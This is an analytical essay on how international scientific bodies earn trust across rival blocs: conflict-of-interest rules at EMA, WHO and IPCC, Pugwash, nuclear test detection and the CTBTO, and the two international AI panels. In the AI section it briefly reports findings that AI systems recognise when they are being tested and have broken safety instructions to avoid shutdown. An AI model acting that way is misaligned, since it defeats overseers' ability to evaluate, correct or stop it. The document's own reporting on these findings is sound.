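International bodies now handle experts' interests in very different ways. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, is the most open of the three bodies below.

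| Body | When experts declare interests | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Before taking part, with regular updates | Each expert's declaration, in a public database |
| WHO | Before a meeting or appointment | Members' names and a summary of relevant interests |
| IPCC | Before authors start work, with yearly updates | Nothing, unless the IPCC tolerates a conflict it cannot resolve |

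A public database lets a rival government check the declarations itself, but also search them for embarrassing details. The agency excludes or restricts experts according to how direct their interests are, so the public can compare its decisions with its rules. At the WHO, officials decide which interests are relevant enough to publish, and the public has to trust their selection.

The IPCC relies most heavily on trust in its own leaders. According to the IPCC (2024), each working group's bureau reviews its authors' conflict-of-interest forms and can refer cases to a conflicts committee, made up of the panel's senior scientists and two legal experts from its parent bodies. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment ends. This protects volunteers' privacy, but a government that suspects the IPCC's leaders cannot check their decisions. The policy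 covers only current interests, which include a pending job application but not an ambition to apply. Under that rule, Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General would count only once he became a candidate.

In a paper that the IPCC (2026) prepared for its Bangkok session, some of its own bureau members also criticised the process, calling it opaque and saying that the working groups treated similar cases differently. Several wanted nominees to submit forms before selection, because finding a conflict after choosing a team of authors is very disruptive. Saudi Arabia's representative and several African members objected that this would be impractical with thousands of nominees and could put off experts from developing countries. The objection has some force, because a country with few climate specialists may find it harder to replace one who works for an energy company.

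### Whether disclosure raises trust

Studies give little evidence that people trust experts more after reading their declarations of interest. In a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to judge invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial when they learnt that a company had paid for it, even if its methods were rigorous. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues surveyed 1,388 American adults before and after the government published companies' payments to doctors. Trust in doctors fell slightly, whether or not people knew that their own doctor had taken money.

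Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, and about $24 if they had to disclose how they were paid. Disclosure seemed to make them feel free to exaggerate, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough.

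Advisers behaved better when they could avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), found that many turned down a conflicting payment if they knew they would have to disclose it. None of these experiments involved governments, which have staff to investigate an expert's background and more time than a student guessing the value of coins. Governments can also discover what a body has left out, as journalists did with the WHO's influenza advisers. On this evidence, an assessment body gains most by keeping out experts with serious conflicts. Publishing the remaining interests gives it a strong reason to do so, though the declarations may reduce trust in it somewhat at first.

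## Private meetings and shared measurements: Pugwash and nuclear test detection

Many of the scientists from both Cold War blocs who first discussed nuclear weapons with each other had helped build them, and most depended on a government for their laboratories. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would have excluded nearly everyone worth hearing. So they talked in private, where nobody had to defend an official position. Later, seismologists from both blocs designed a network of instruments that sends the same readings to every member government.

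### The first conference

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists of every political persuasion to discuss the danger of thermonuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist, offered to pay for a meeting if it was held in his birthplace, the town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, according to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an article on the Nobel Prize website, lists seven Americans, three Soviet citizens, three Japanese and one Chinese among them.

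Everyone attended as an individual. In the West, the organisers and national groups of scientists issued the invitations, but the Soviet Academy of Sciences picked the Soviet participants, and the Communist Party had to approve their travel.

Pugwash met behind closed doors. According to Scientific Russia, journalists learned only at the end which issues the participants had discussed. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote an account of the first meeting that August, later published as *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*. He valued the informal talks most, because a man could respond "with a frown or a smile without having to say anything". Chinese and Western AI scientists now hold similar unofficial meetings.

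### The charge of serving Moscow

Eaton soon became an embarrassment to the organisers because he campaigned for friendship with the Soviet Union and accepted its Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that in October of that year three of the scientists published a letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* stating that he had paid for three conferences in Canada and a large part of the cost of one in Austria. The organisers were distancing themselves from him, and their official history reduced his role to money and logistics.

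In 1961 staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis treating the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. The charge had some basis, because Western members could criticise their own governments, and many did, but Soviet members could not. An Academy official, Vladimir Pavlichenko, had accompanied the three Soviet scientists in 1957. When Moscow sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile in 1980, his colleagues would have risked their careers by defending him at a conference. Any public statement that both sides could sign was therefore likely to be harder on Washington than on Moscow.

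This control also made the Soviet members useful to talk to. If they said only what Moscow allowed, a new idea from them was a sign of what Moscow might consider.

### Influence on the test ban and missile defence

The best-documented example concerns the test ban. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic earthquake recorders, soon nicknamed "black boxes", inside each other's countries. The Soviet government took up the idea in the official talks that autumn, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes.

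Moscow wanted the boxes to replace foreign inspectors, while Washington wanted both boxes and inspectors. By January 1963 the Americans thought they might manage with seven boxes on Soviet territory, but the Soviets would accept only three. The Americans also wanted eight to ten inspections a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had privately said that so few would be enough. The negotiator denied it, and without a shared record of the conversation, neither side could prove its version.

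That summer the two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty provided for neither boxes nor inspectors. Pugwash had influenced the negotiations but had little visible effect on this treaty.

Pugwash's influence on missile defence is harder to judge. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Soviet participants found it strange to object to defence, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson much the same in 1967. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

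The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the private meetings considerable credit for this change, because Soviet physicists took the argument home to their leaders. Sceptics reply that Moscow wanted a treaty for simpler reasons, since its own defences were expensive and might not work, and a treaty would hold back a more advanced American system. The Soviet scientists who came to Pugwash also advised their government through official channels, so it is hard to know what they would have recommended without the meetings.

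British Pugwash (2025) says Pugwash scientists provided an unofficial channel between the American and Soviet governments during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis mainly through their own letters and through Robert Kennedy's talks with the Soviet ambassador. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), who set out to record the movement's recent history, describe its impact on world politics as "modest". The Nobel committee thought more highly of it and gave Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, its main organiser, the 1995 Peace Prize.

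### Pugwash after the invasion of Ukraine

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the leaders of Pugwash (2022) called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian troops. They also proposed that Ukraine recognise Crimea as Russian and give up joining NATO. These were two of Moscow's main demands, so the statement gave Western critics a good reason to repeat the old charge.

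The national Pugwash groups issued their own statements. The Canadian group condemned the attack and asked Russia to restore the situation that existed before it. The Argentine and Brazilian groups said the intervention violated the UN Charter. The Russian committee posted a text by leading members of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2022), who wrote that years of confrontation had "led to an acute military conflict".

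Pugwash had little to gain from a statement on Crimea. Its members can discuss a border in private without agreeing on it, but if the movement publishes a position, one side will conclude that the hosts have already decided.

Pugwash still meets, and in 2025 it held a workshop on nuclear dangers in Istanbul in January and its 63rd conference in Hiroshima in November. Its leaders have since issued statements on the attacks on Venezuela and Iran. Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, is now secretary-general. The Russian committee remains close to the state. Its chairman, Mikhail Kovalchuk, runs the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, and presents a television programme. In December 2024 the programme featured a deputy foreign minister as his guest and an item on Pugwash's history, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The "New World Reality"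 and the History of the Pugwash Movement* (2025).

### The network agreed in 1958

Governments had first tried to settle the science of a test ban officially. The United States refused to sign any ban it could not police. Khrushchev thought technical talks were a way of delaying a political decision, but he agreed to them in May 1958. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said his experts would treat the question as purely scientific and would probably need no political guidance.

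Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met colleagues from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania in Geneva that July. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the three American delegates were an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. The Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov brought a senior diplomat.

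The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because rock can contain the radioactive debris and leave only the shaking of the ground as evidence. They had measurements from just one such test, an American explosion called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

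Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 listening posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships, or about 180 in all. He expected it to identify 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

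The delegations accepted Penney's plan and reported in August that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. But they did not settle who would order an inspection. The Western side wanted every unexplained event to trigger one, and the Soviets wanted a veto over each inspection.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. The fastest waves, called P-waves, carry this push through the Earth much as sound travels through air, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake usually happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other. This pushes the rock in some directions and pulls it in others, so some stations should first record a downward movement.

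In 1958 the direction of the first ground movement was the only test the experts accepted for telling an explosion from an earthquake. It works poorly for weak signals, because background vibration hides the first movement. The Western experts also pointed out that a country running its own station could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

Seismologists found a better test in the 1960s. A seismic event produces P-waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, and slower waves that spread over the surface. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves, so researchers measure an event's magnitude separately from each kind of wave. In data from Nevada, earthquakes had surface-wave magnitudes about 0.8 higher than explosions with the same P-wave magnitude. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, and each whole unit means waves ten times as large, so the earthquakes'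 surface waves were more than six times as large.

Location also helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions, because nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres down. Richards and Zavales cite a 1983 study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above. The study identified 90% of them as earthquakes from their depth or their position well out at sea, and classified the rest by comparing the two magnitudes.

### New data and the "big hole"

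The 1958 agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected. They believed Penney's network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, and that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like a five-kiloton test. Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the new figures.

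Soviet delegates also distrusted the international staff who would run the posts. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from that winter, they asked how they could know that the staff would not cover up cheating by the United States and Britain. They wanted each country's own citizens to run the posts on its territory.

Then the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military, published a way to hide a nuclear test. A tightly buried bomb crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity instead, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, and much less energy escapes as waves. Latter calculated that this method, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An explosion 20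 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb might then look like a one-kiloton test.

American and British technical advisers wrote that the "large hole" had introduced "a new kind of uncertainty" (U.S. State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*). The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

### The split of 1959

Soviet, American and British scientists met again in Geneva in November 1959 as Technical Working Group 2. They had the same recordings of the Nevada tests but interpreted them in opposite ways.

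| Question | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the Blanca test | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year at least as strong as one kiloton | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| Effect of a large cavity | Up to 300 times weaker | Almost none, or even a stronger signal |

Much of the difference came from which readings each side included. Stations between about 1,000 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion lie in a "shadow zone", where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left their readings out, which raised the average. The Americans kept every reading, and their statistician, John Tukey, accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. The Soviets also objected that the American seismographs did not match the specification agreed in 1958, and the Americans replied that no existing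 instrument did.

By 1981, the formula seismologists used for Nevada gave a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 3.9, midway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site, which a treaty would have had to monitor, the figure is about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had estimated. The Americans had also greatly overestimated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. An American seismologist had told Congress to expect 100 to 500 a year that resembled a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s it was clear that almost none in the Soviet Union and China did.

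The Americans were right in principle about cavities. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, presented the theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. The argument was harder to dismiss because Bethe had no wish to help the ban's opponents, and the Soviets eventually admitted that it was sound in theory.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no evidence that either delegation disbelieved its own arguments. The Soviets wanted a quick treaty and the Americans wanted certainty that it would work, and the data were limited enough to support either position. The group could not write a joint conclusion. Its report has one annex of agreed improvements and three giving the Soviet, American and British views separately.

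### How seismologists rebuilt trust

Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which gave seismologists the evidence they had lacked in 1959. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva acted on a Swedish proposal and set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries. Console's *The GSE Story* traces the group's origins to working papers that several delegations had submitted.

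The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts had to design an international network, but its mandate excluded the question of whether that network would be good enough to police a treaty, a political question that had confused the earlier talks. In 1984 its Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman, reported that the members had unanimously adopted their third report (*Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament*). Starting that year, the group also ran three worldwide trials of collecting and sharing data.

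Private scientists went further. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, but the United States continued and said that a complete ban could not be verified. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the project, the Americans would set up three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet instruments would go to the United States in return. American seismologists had installed the first station by July (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)). That autumn the partners agreed to link all six stations by computer to each other and to laboratories in both countries (NRDC).

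In September 1987, 14 American scientists joined Soviet colleagues near Semipalatinsk to set off three large chemical explosions and test how well the stations recorded them. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests, which seriously limited the arrangement. Both partners also wanted a test ban, so the US government had some reason to discount their enthusiasm. But it could no longer argue that Moscow would never admit foreign instruments. In 1988, each government officially measured an explosion at the other's test site.

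### A network without a verdict

Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994. The conference needed consensus and did not get it, mainly because of India, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026)). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the monitoring network. By February 2026, 307 of its planned 337 facilities were certified and working. The network detects seismic waves, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

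Fifty main seismic stations send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and 120 more supply recordings on request. Every member state can get both the raw data and the centre's list of events. The treaty leaves it to governments to judge what each event was. An IAEA inspection, by contrast, can lead to a vote finding that a state has broken its obligations.

Richards and Zavales calculate that the network's 50 main stations can detect weaker events than the experts of 1960 expected from 170. The network recorded all six North Korean tests, and more than 100 facilities detected the last one, in September 2017, within hours (CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026)). Those cases did not require much trust in the network, though, since North Korea announced the tests itself.

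The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine have yet to ratify it, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can order an on-site inspection, but the organisation still practises them. In November 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing one in Namibia.

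### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide such tests. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued the same day, Floyd said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. He added that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

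China's ambassador in Vienna quickly cited Floyd's statement to refute the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the statement was weak evidence that China had not tested, because the network would have been very unlikely to identify a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes. It was almost as likely to detect nothing if China had conducted such a test as if it had not.

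On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event's magnitude as 2.75. Floyd (2026) then said in a fuller statement that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, and that the data could not show what had caused them. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart and, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), more than 100 kilometres from China's old test site at Lop Nur. These distances do not rule out a Chinese test, because such weak events are hard to locate precisely.

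The American account is physically possible. The magnitude-to-yield formula for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, extrapolated far below the explosions it was based on, gives about five tonnes of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an American scientific review which found that setting off an explosion in a rock cavity would make it appear 20 to 40 times smaller. The signal would then fit a muffled test of 100 to 200 tonnes, though it would also fit a small earthquake.

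NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a pattern of seismic waves that an explosion could have produced. It warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no sign of a test in satellite images, though a hidden test might leave none (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). As of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the charge (PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026). The American official would not say whether Washington had evidence beyond the seismic data (Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

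Both governments had motives for their positions. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Beijing called the accusation a pretext. If the accusation were true, China would be breaking its commitments under a treaty it has signed. On the published evidence, the accusation is possible but unproven.

### Reasons the network has kept its standing

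Physics helped a great deal because seismic waves cross borders, so a government cannot withhold them as China withheld the Wuhan laboratories' records. Governments also agreed on the instruments before any disputed event, which prevents arguments like the one the two sides had about seismographs in 1959.

Sharing raw data does not guarantee agreement, since the scientists of 1959 had the same recordings and still split by bloc. But it does let outsiders check a claim. Norway is an American ally, so NORSAR's refusal to endorse the accusation carries more weight than a Chinese denial.

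The organisation gives no verdicts, so governments cannot accuse it of giving a false one. In 2026 this left Washington and Beijing to argue over what a single weak signal meant. Floyd's first statement came closest to a verdict, and one side used it immediately. He would have done better to start with his second statement, which described what the network had recorded and what it could not determine.

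Better measurements made a complete test ban possible, but the governments' interest in a treaty probably mattered most. By the late 1960s seismologists could already meet the standard that the United States had set in 1963, yet negotiators did not finish the ban until 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers had tested their designs many times.

Small muffled explosions remain the weak point in test detection. Floyd said in April 2026 that the organisation had more work to do to convince governments that it would detect any test (Rudaw). The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a muffled, or "decoupled", test looks like (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). If Chinese seismologists recorded the next such experiment alongside the Americans, as Soviet and American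 scientists did in 1987, both governments would have the same reference signals to use in the next dispute.

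## The two international AI panels and the disputes over their independence

A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, hold most of the evidence about the most capable AI systems, so neither international AI panel has anything like the seismic network. The AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel review what companies and researchers choose to publish, and neither can demand to see a model or a company's records. Governments cannot check much of that evidence either, so they judge the panels largely by who sits on them, who pays for them and who controls the text of their reports.

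### The AI Safety Report

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most capable AI. They wanted a shared account of the science. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to lead a review. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in New Delhi. The research moved too fast for a yearly report, so the team also issued two short updates in autumn 2025.

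About 100 experts contribute to each edition. A writing group, mostly academics, drafts the text. Some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominate advisers who comment on the drafts. Staff from research institutes, charities and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also reviewed them.

The chair and the writers have the final say over the text, so a government's nominee cannot veto a sentence but can record a dissent. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so in the interim report, objecting that its language made the outlook for humanity seem bleak no matter what anyone did.

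This arrangement avoids the IPCC's negotiations over individual sentences, and a government whose adviser has read the drafts can hardly claim to be surprised by the findings. But that government has not agreed to the findings, so it can disown them more easily than it could an IPCC summary it had approved. Britain also houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, so a suspicious government could reasonably ask how much British officials influence the drafts.

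The 2026 edition found that AI systems were improving quickly but unevenly, and that some could tell a safety test from real use. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

Britain, the EU and China back the review. Russia did not attend the Bletchley summit and has had no part in the review. An American nominee advised on the 2025 edition, which the team mostly wrote while Joe Biden was president, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. The Trump administration seems to object to the subject itself, and Bengio could hardly have met that objection by running the review differently. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about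 safety" would not win the AI future.

### One chair for two panels

Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Other people have also had roles in both bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the advisory group for the 2025 AI Safety Report, now sits on the UN panel. Amandeep Gill, a UN under-secretary-general who represented the UN in the same group, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

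The overlap matters to readers who want a second opinion. A government that suspects bias gains almost nothing from a second warning by the same body, but a good deal from one by an unrelated body. A warning from a second panel with the same chair falls somewhere in between, and if the government's doubts concern Bengio himself, it adds little more than a repeat from the first panel.

The two panels seem to share some thinking. Bengio's team warned in January 2025 of an "evidence dilemma", meaning that proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it, and the UN panel adopted the same phrase in July 2026. Bengio has warned since 2023 that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and he co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design safer AI. A government that considers him an alarmed campaigner has a reason to discount both reports.

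Yet he is one of 40 members on the UN panel, and Ressa is best known for her work on disinformation. The UN panel also covers jobs, children, languages and human rights, which the AI Safety Report treats more briefly or leaves out. The arrangement can also help the two panels define terms consistently. If they defined "loss of control" differently, every government would have an excuse to pick the panel it preferred. But a second chair known for optimism about AI would make any alarming finding the two panels shared much harder to dismiss.

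### How the UN chose its experts

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, after months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to the think tank CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the panel's rules. The panel must produce a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research, and may add briefs on particular topics. It presents the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society.

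The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. This probably made agreement easier, because rival governments are most secretive about their weapons. But it excludes some of the uses they fear most from one another. Military and non-military uses are also hard to separate, since an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to both a company's security team and an army.

Anyone could apply, and the UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people. The resolution allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. The final list had 19 women and 21 men, including two Americans, two Chinese, one Russian and one Iranian. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

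In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Tony Oweke describes a dispute behind the consensus. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that those countries wanted governments to give the panel administrative guidance and have a larger say in nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

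The richer countries largely won. UN members do not review or approve the panel's findings, so delegates cannot delete sentences as they do at the IPCC. This lets the panel work quickly but gives governments less reason to feel that the text is theirs. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so the panel had to write its own.

### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as The Republic reported, and so did Russia and China.

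The United States had insisted on a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Newsday adds that Washington refused to cede authority over AI and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

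The panel cannot regulate anything, so the charge of overreach does not fit its mandate well, though Washington may have been thinking of what the Global Dialogue could become. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the resolution did not require Guterres to explain why he chose one candidate over another, although he did have to publish his criteria.

A more open selection would probably not have changed the American vote. The panel had not yet met, so Washington was not reacting to a finding, and five weeks earlier President Trump had ordered the withdrawal from 66 other international organisations. The evidence against this view is that the United States had let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, when the text already contained the mandate it condemned in February. On the same day, though, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former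 Soviet states, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. American policy on international bodies probably hardened between August and February, and the list of panel members gave Washington an opportunity to express that change.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Replacing him would resolve Ukraine's objection but not the American one.

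China's representative welcomed the chance to shape the panel's priorities. He wanted it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue", and to reflect the experience of countries at every stage of development. The developing countries' bloc, speaking with China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the panel much as the UN does, as the body that turns scattered research into a factual base for the governments' dialogue.

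Russia has said less about the science. Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the foreign ministry gave both new UN bodies "special attention" at a meeting about defending Russia's approach to AI in negotiations. Moscow evidently thinks the panel is worth taking part in, but the statement reads like preparation for a negotiation. India was also cautious. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), told the General Assembly in June that the panel's work must stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate that governments had agreed (*Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*).

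### Who runs the secretariat

A secretariat books meetings and raises money, and it can also influence drafts. Accounts of the UN panel's secretariat conflict. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and wanted to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden write in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the secretariat "currently sits within" ODET.

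The UN's documents support a different part of each account. The resolution does not mention ODET and asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including an interagency working group on AI. In practice, Gill and his staff at ODET coordinate the secretariat, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, supply some of its members.

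The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 secretariat staff. Nine work for ODET and hold every post in coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Another nine, from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and other UN bodies, served as rapporteurs. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped to draft and edit. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters.

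The secretariat is therefore a mixed team run by ODET. This falls short of what governments wanted, though it is better than its critics feared. ODET promotes the UN's digital policies, so it has an interest in what the panel concludes. Having the three editors report separately is a sensible protection, but it depends on the panel's members having time to direct them.

### Who pays

The resolution gave the panel no new budget, and the UN was short of cash when the panel began. According to a UN transcript, the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease asked Guterres how a system with no money would support the panel, and Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found. By July 2026 the panel had four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy created with the fortune of eBay's founder.

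Under the resolution, donors' contributions should be public. The panel named the donors, but as Tucker and colleagues point out, it did not publish the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind help. They say this is not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has itself received Omidyar money, so the criticism does not come from the panel's natural opponents.

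The list of donors may matter more for cross-bloc trust than the missing amounts. Three of the four donors are allies of the United States, and the fourth is American. None comes from China, Russia or the developing world, where the panel has most of its political support. A Chinese contribution would balance the list but give Washington another reason to stay away.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

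The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel prepared it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the panel's own page, *Preliminary Report*, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

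On frontier risks, the panel wrote that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It thought advanced systems might let inexperienced people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. It also found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them.

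The panel acknowledged that developers mostly design the safety tests of their own systems and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, so assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

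Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relied on the same kind of evidence to describe AI's progress. They have a point. One of the three tests in the report's main chart of progress is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems whose development OpenAI paid for. The best score on it rose from 19% to 88% in little more than a year. AI's rapid progress is not in doubt, but a government that distrusts AI companies would want to know who funded the measurements, and the panel could easily have included that information.

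The same critics ask why the panel emphasized catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They object that the panel has not published how it ranked its topics, but they do not question those members' integrity. The two complaints, about priorities and method, resemble a request Britain made in February, when its representative urged the members to agree on how to use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the procedure.

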